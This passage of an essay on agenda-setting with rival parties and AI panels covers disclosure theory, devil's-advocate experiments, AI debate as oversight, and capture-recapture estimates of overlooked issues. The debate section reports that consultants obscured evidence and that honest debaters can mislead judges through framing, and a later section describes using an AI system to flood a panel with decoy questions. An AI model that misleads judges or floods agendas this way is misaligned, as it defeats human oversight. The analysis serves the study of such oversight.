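Suppose a mining consortium wants a small reserve, a conservation trust wants a large one, and the full facts support reserving 40 per cent of the area. If the panel is heading for 30 per cent, the trust gains by disclosing the missing facts, and if it is heading for 50, the consortium does. The panel doesn't need to know what facts exist or be suspicious of silence, as a buyer must with Milgrom's lone salesman.

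Suppose there are also facts about whether the council may reserve anything at all. The consortium holds its licence from the council, and the trust expects to manage the reserve. Both would lose if the panel learned that the council had no such right, so neither mentions it. The log would show two parties arguing hard over every percentage point, and an inspector might well take that as proof that the issues had been thoroughly debated.

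Opposed parties also have more reason to look for evidence than a single investigator does. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 result by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who studied organisers that cannot see how hard an investigator works and can pay only according to the final decision. A single investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision unchanged, and the organiser cannot distinguish this from finding nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to keep looking.

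Competition can also reduce what people learn. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for one consumer in five. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it has a more than 50 per cent chance of working well for them. Each company can stay silent or publish a test that shows consumers whether its own drug will work for them. The table gives the share of all consumers who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

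| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25 and 25 per cent | 40 and 20 per cent |
| Company 1 publishes | 20 and 40 per cent | 34 and 34 per cent |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its competitor does, because publishing its tests turns away the consumers its drug won't help. Both therefore stay silent and each sell to 25 per cent of consumers, although each would sell to 34 per cent if they agreed to publish. If each company can also publish tests of the other's drug, each wants to expose its competitor, and consumers can learn everything.

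Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed never to leave people less informed than collusion would, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party could supply alone any information that all of them could supply together. Organisers of rival agendas should therefore let every rival commission evidence on any subject, including the other side's proposals. If they asked the consortium to brief the panel only on mining and the trust only on nature reserves, they would put both in the same position as the drug companies.

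The theorem also assumes that information costs nothing. When it is expensive, the richer side has an advantage. *Information gatekeepers* models two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence to sway a decision-maker, and shows that as one side's costs rise, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. Volunteers in a laboratory behaved much as the model predicted. Adding more parties does not necessarily help, because each may leave the expense to the others. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, additional parties can leave a decision-maker worse off when disclosing verifiable facts is costly.

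The council could deal with part of this by paying for every rival's research and giving each rival the same AI model. Equal computing time would not be enough if one party used a better model, since Anthis and colleagues found that some models influenced the result more than others.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

Organisers who cannot find a real opponent often appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal at the group's request, whatever their own view. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this practice in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

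In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose among eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone started below $150,000. The experimenters controlled the messages and showed each participant prewritten arguments that appeared to come from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups, sincerely favoured high compensation in others, and in the rest made the same case for high compensation after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

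Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate making identical arguments came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

The second experiment tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose own opinion the group did not know, one known to disagree with the assigned case, and one known to believe it. All four typed the same script during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions; even the devil's advocate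 known to believe the case did not. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat role-players differently, partly because nobody can change the mind of someone who is acting.

Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and the dissenter helped by making other people think, whether or not the dissenter was right. Other research looked at how groups search for information and what they decide. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports that, among 201 employees and managers in groups of three, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members disagreed at the start chose the right candidate more often than groups that agreed on a wrong one,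 even when no member had favoured the right one at first.

That last finding conflicts with Stasser and Titus, who found that divided groups did no better than groups that leaned one way. The two studies used different materials and group sizes, so dissent probably helps a group find hidden facts only in some settings.

Assigned dissent is still useful. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises more than 20 years of research in which devil's advocates improved group performance over methods that relied on experts without any conflict. Dialectical inquiry, where the critic must also propose a rival plan, did too. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups that both disagreed at the start and had a devil's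 advocate showed less tendency to keep backing a losing alternative.

A devil's advocate's larger weakness in setting an agenda is that the role usually comes with an assigned subject. If the council tells an agent to attack the 30 per cent recommendation, the agent will probably argue for 10 or 50, whereas an animal welfare group would raise animals even if nobody had asked. Nemeth's explanation also depends on listeners knowing that the speaker is playing a part. The organisers of an AI panel could hide this from the other agents, which might remove the problem of insincerity but would not broaden the subject.

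### Two AI systems on opposite sides

The best-developed proposal for rival AI systems is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) sets out the basic protocol:

1. The judge receives a question.
2. One AI system, the Proposer, argues for an answer.
3. Another, the Responder, argues for the opposite answer.
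4. They take turns for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The judge decides whether the transcript proves the Proposer's answer.

Debate suits long records because the debaters can narrow a large dispute down to a small one. Suppose the Proposer claims that a chain of a billion steps is sound. The Responder asks for the chain's intermediate result at the midpoint and picks the half that contains a mistake. They keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after 30 rounds (2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion) one step is left for the judge to check. A random sample would almost certainly miss that step. In theory, if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

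Recent experiments support the more modest hope that debate can make human judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A smaller gain on related subtopics, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, had a p-value of 1.0, so it isn't evidence of a lasting benefit. AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that fall could be due to chance.

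A second AI system seems to help partly by bringing out what the first one hides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer and the judge questions the consultant. Judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

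The advantage shrinks as the debaters become more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but every game's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debater can mislead a judge, who may verify a true claim and still take the wrong meaning from it because the debater chose how to present the evidence. For example, a debater might truthfully tell the panel's judge that a 30 per cent reserve leaves 70 per cent free to use now, without mentioning that nearly all of that 70 per cent is out of reach for centuries. An opponent can supply the missing context, and framing effects often shrink when people hear both frames.

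A greater limit for this purpose is that the protocol takes the question as given. If the judge asks whether 30 per cent is the best of three shares, the Proposer defends 30 and the Responder attacks it, but neither can win by showing that the council had no right to ask.

Organisers could let the Responder also win by naming a question that nobody had asked and whose answer would change the result. The judge would then have to decide whether the new question matters, which is harder than checking one step. Two copies of one model would be a poor choice of debaters, since they probably overlook the same issues.

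### Estimating what both lists missed

The overlap between two independent lists shows roughly how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

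Lists of issues work in the same way. Suppose party A lists 40 issues and party B lists 30, with 20 on both lists. A has found 20 of B's 30, or two-thirds. If A has found the same share of all the issues, its 40 are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 60. In general, if A lists M items, B lists n, and m are on both, the estimated total is

N = Mn / m

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different issues, so the parties have probably missed about 10.

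This formula is biased when the numbers are small. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

N = (M + 1)(n + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the two parties it gives 41 × 31 / 21 − 1, or about 59.5. The variance of this estimate is

(M + 1)(n + 1)(M − m)(n − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

which comes to about 26, for a standard error of 5.1. A 95 per cent range for the total runs from about 50 to 70, so the parties may have missed nothing or as many as 20 issues.

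In *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) applied the method to a search for randomised trials published in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* between January 1984 and October 1994. They searched once with the Medline database and once by reading through the journal, and the two searches together found 158 trials. The estimated total was 160, with a 95 per cent range of 158 to 164, so they had probably missed 2 trials and at most about 6. The people reading the journal overlooked some articles, while the Medline search missed others because their indexing or abstracts did not identify the design.

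The method depends on that difference. Spoor and colleagues warn that if an item on one list is more likely than other items to be on the second, the estimate will be too low. This happens when the parties think alike. Suppose 100 issues really matter, and 40 of them would never occur to anyone with A's and B's shared background. A and B could still list 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common. Their lists would look the same as if only 60 issues mattered, so the estimate would again be 60, and the parties would think they had missed 10 issues when they had missed 50.

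Opponents can produce the opposite error. If each side lists only the questions that help it, lists of 40 and 30 questions may share only 5, and the formula then gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 5 = 240. That estimate is too high if both sides knew of far more questions in common than the 5 they both chose to list.

A third list from someone quite different is a good check on an estimate made from two. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, searched for articles on the quality of care for injured adults. Two medical databases yielded 174 articles, and the estimated total was 186 (95 per cent range 180 to 194). Adding a database for nursing and related professions brought the number found to 186, but raised the estimated total to 236 (range 211 to 284). The two ranges don't overlap because neither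 allows for the chance that the databases used so far all miss the same articles.

For the narrower set of 40 articles in their review, Stelfox and colleagues estimated that they had missed only 3. They suggest that reviewers might stop searching once they have found, say, 80 per cent of the estimated total. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, tried this idea on articles about osteoporosis. Four databases had found 1,246 potentially relevant titles and abstracts, about 68 per cent of an estimated 1,838. They wanted more studies before anyone relied on the rule.

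An auditor who used it for agendas would also have to decide which issues count as the same, for instance whether one party's "who is entitled to decide?" matches the other's "does the council need a treaty?" Small changes in how the auditor matches issues have large effects.

| Issues on both lists | Different issues listed | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
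| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 25 | 45 | 48 | 3 |

The estimate also gives only the number of missing issues, not what they are or whether any of them matters. An estimate of 10 is a good reason to ask a third party for a list, but an estimate of zero is a weak reason to stop looking if it comes from two ministries in the same government.

### Flooding, silence and the choice of rivals

A party that dislikes a rival's question can crowd it out by submitting many others. Suppose a panel has time for 20 questions, and the welfare group submits ten. A company that wants to keep animals off the agenda uses an AI system to write and submit 990 plausible questions about taxes on asteroid mining. If the organisers draw 20 of the 1,000 by lot, the chance that they pick none of the welfare group's ten is about 82 per cent. Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem does not cover this tactic, because it assumes that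 the decision-maker can process every message without effort.

The organisers could allow each party ten questions, but the company could then set up 99 front groups. A signature requirement like East Belgium's makes front groups harder to create. It also makes entry harder for small groups, and people with more money and education, who tend to take part in politics more, can probably collect signatures more easily. Animals and future generations cannot sign and depend on someone else to propose their questions.

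Rivals may also prefer to leave a subject alone. In the United States of the 1830s, the Whigs and the Democrats fought over banking and tariffs, but both needed votes in the North and the South, so both had reason to keep slavery out of presidential campaigns. Abolitionists founded the Liberty Party to run on the issue in 1840, and its candidate won only about 7,000 votes. The two main parties didn't need a pact to avoid the subject. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when speakers take turns, each may hold back something it would like people to know, because mentioning it would provoke the others to reveal something worse.

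Organisers can make such silences less likely by including a party with little to lose, as the Liberty Party had. But a council that chooses the parties could pick a rival that shares its main assumptions, or one too poor to do the work, and then advertise the contest as proof of its openness. Choosing rivals by lot would prevent this, though a random group of citizens may have no strong objection to anything on the council's list. Letting any group above a threshold nominate itself brings back the problem of front groups.

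Even when the rival is a fierce opponent, the host usually decides which objections count. From 1587 until it dropped the traditional role in 1983, the Catholic Church had a formal devil's advocate who argued against each candidate for sainthood. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. One of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people. According to Nemeth, the Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that hearing him led the Church to examine the evidence more carefully, which is possible but hard to check.

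The space council would face the same choice if it had three logs. Its own panel might recommend a 30 per cent reserve, the welfare group's panel 50 per cent because animals count, and the small states' panel no reserve without a treaty. The council could merge the three agendas and run one more panel, but whoever merged them would decide the order of the questions. If the panel began with who is entitled to decide, it might never reach the percentages. The council could instead hold a vote on the three conclusions, but each might lose to one of the others by a majority, and the voters would be comparing answers to different questions.

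It would be better to keep the three results separate and trace where they diverge. Each party would have to answer the others' main questions in writing. The council would say whether it thinks a treaty is necessary, and the small states would say what share they would support under one. Some disagreements would probably disappear. For example, the small states might accept 30 per cent under a treaty. Others would depend on a premise, such as whether animals count, that comparing logs cannot settle.

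The council could still adopt 30 per cent over the objections. But it would have to explain publicly why it rejected the treaty question and the claim about animals, much as East Belgium's institutions must give reasons when they reject a citizens' recommendation.
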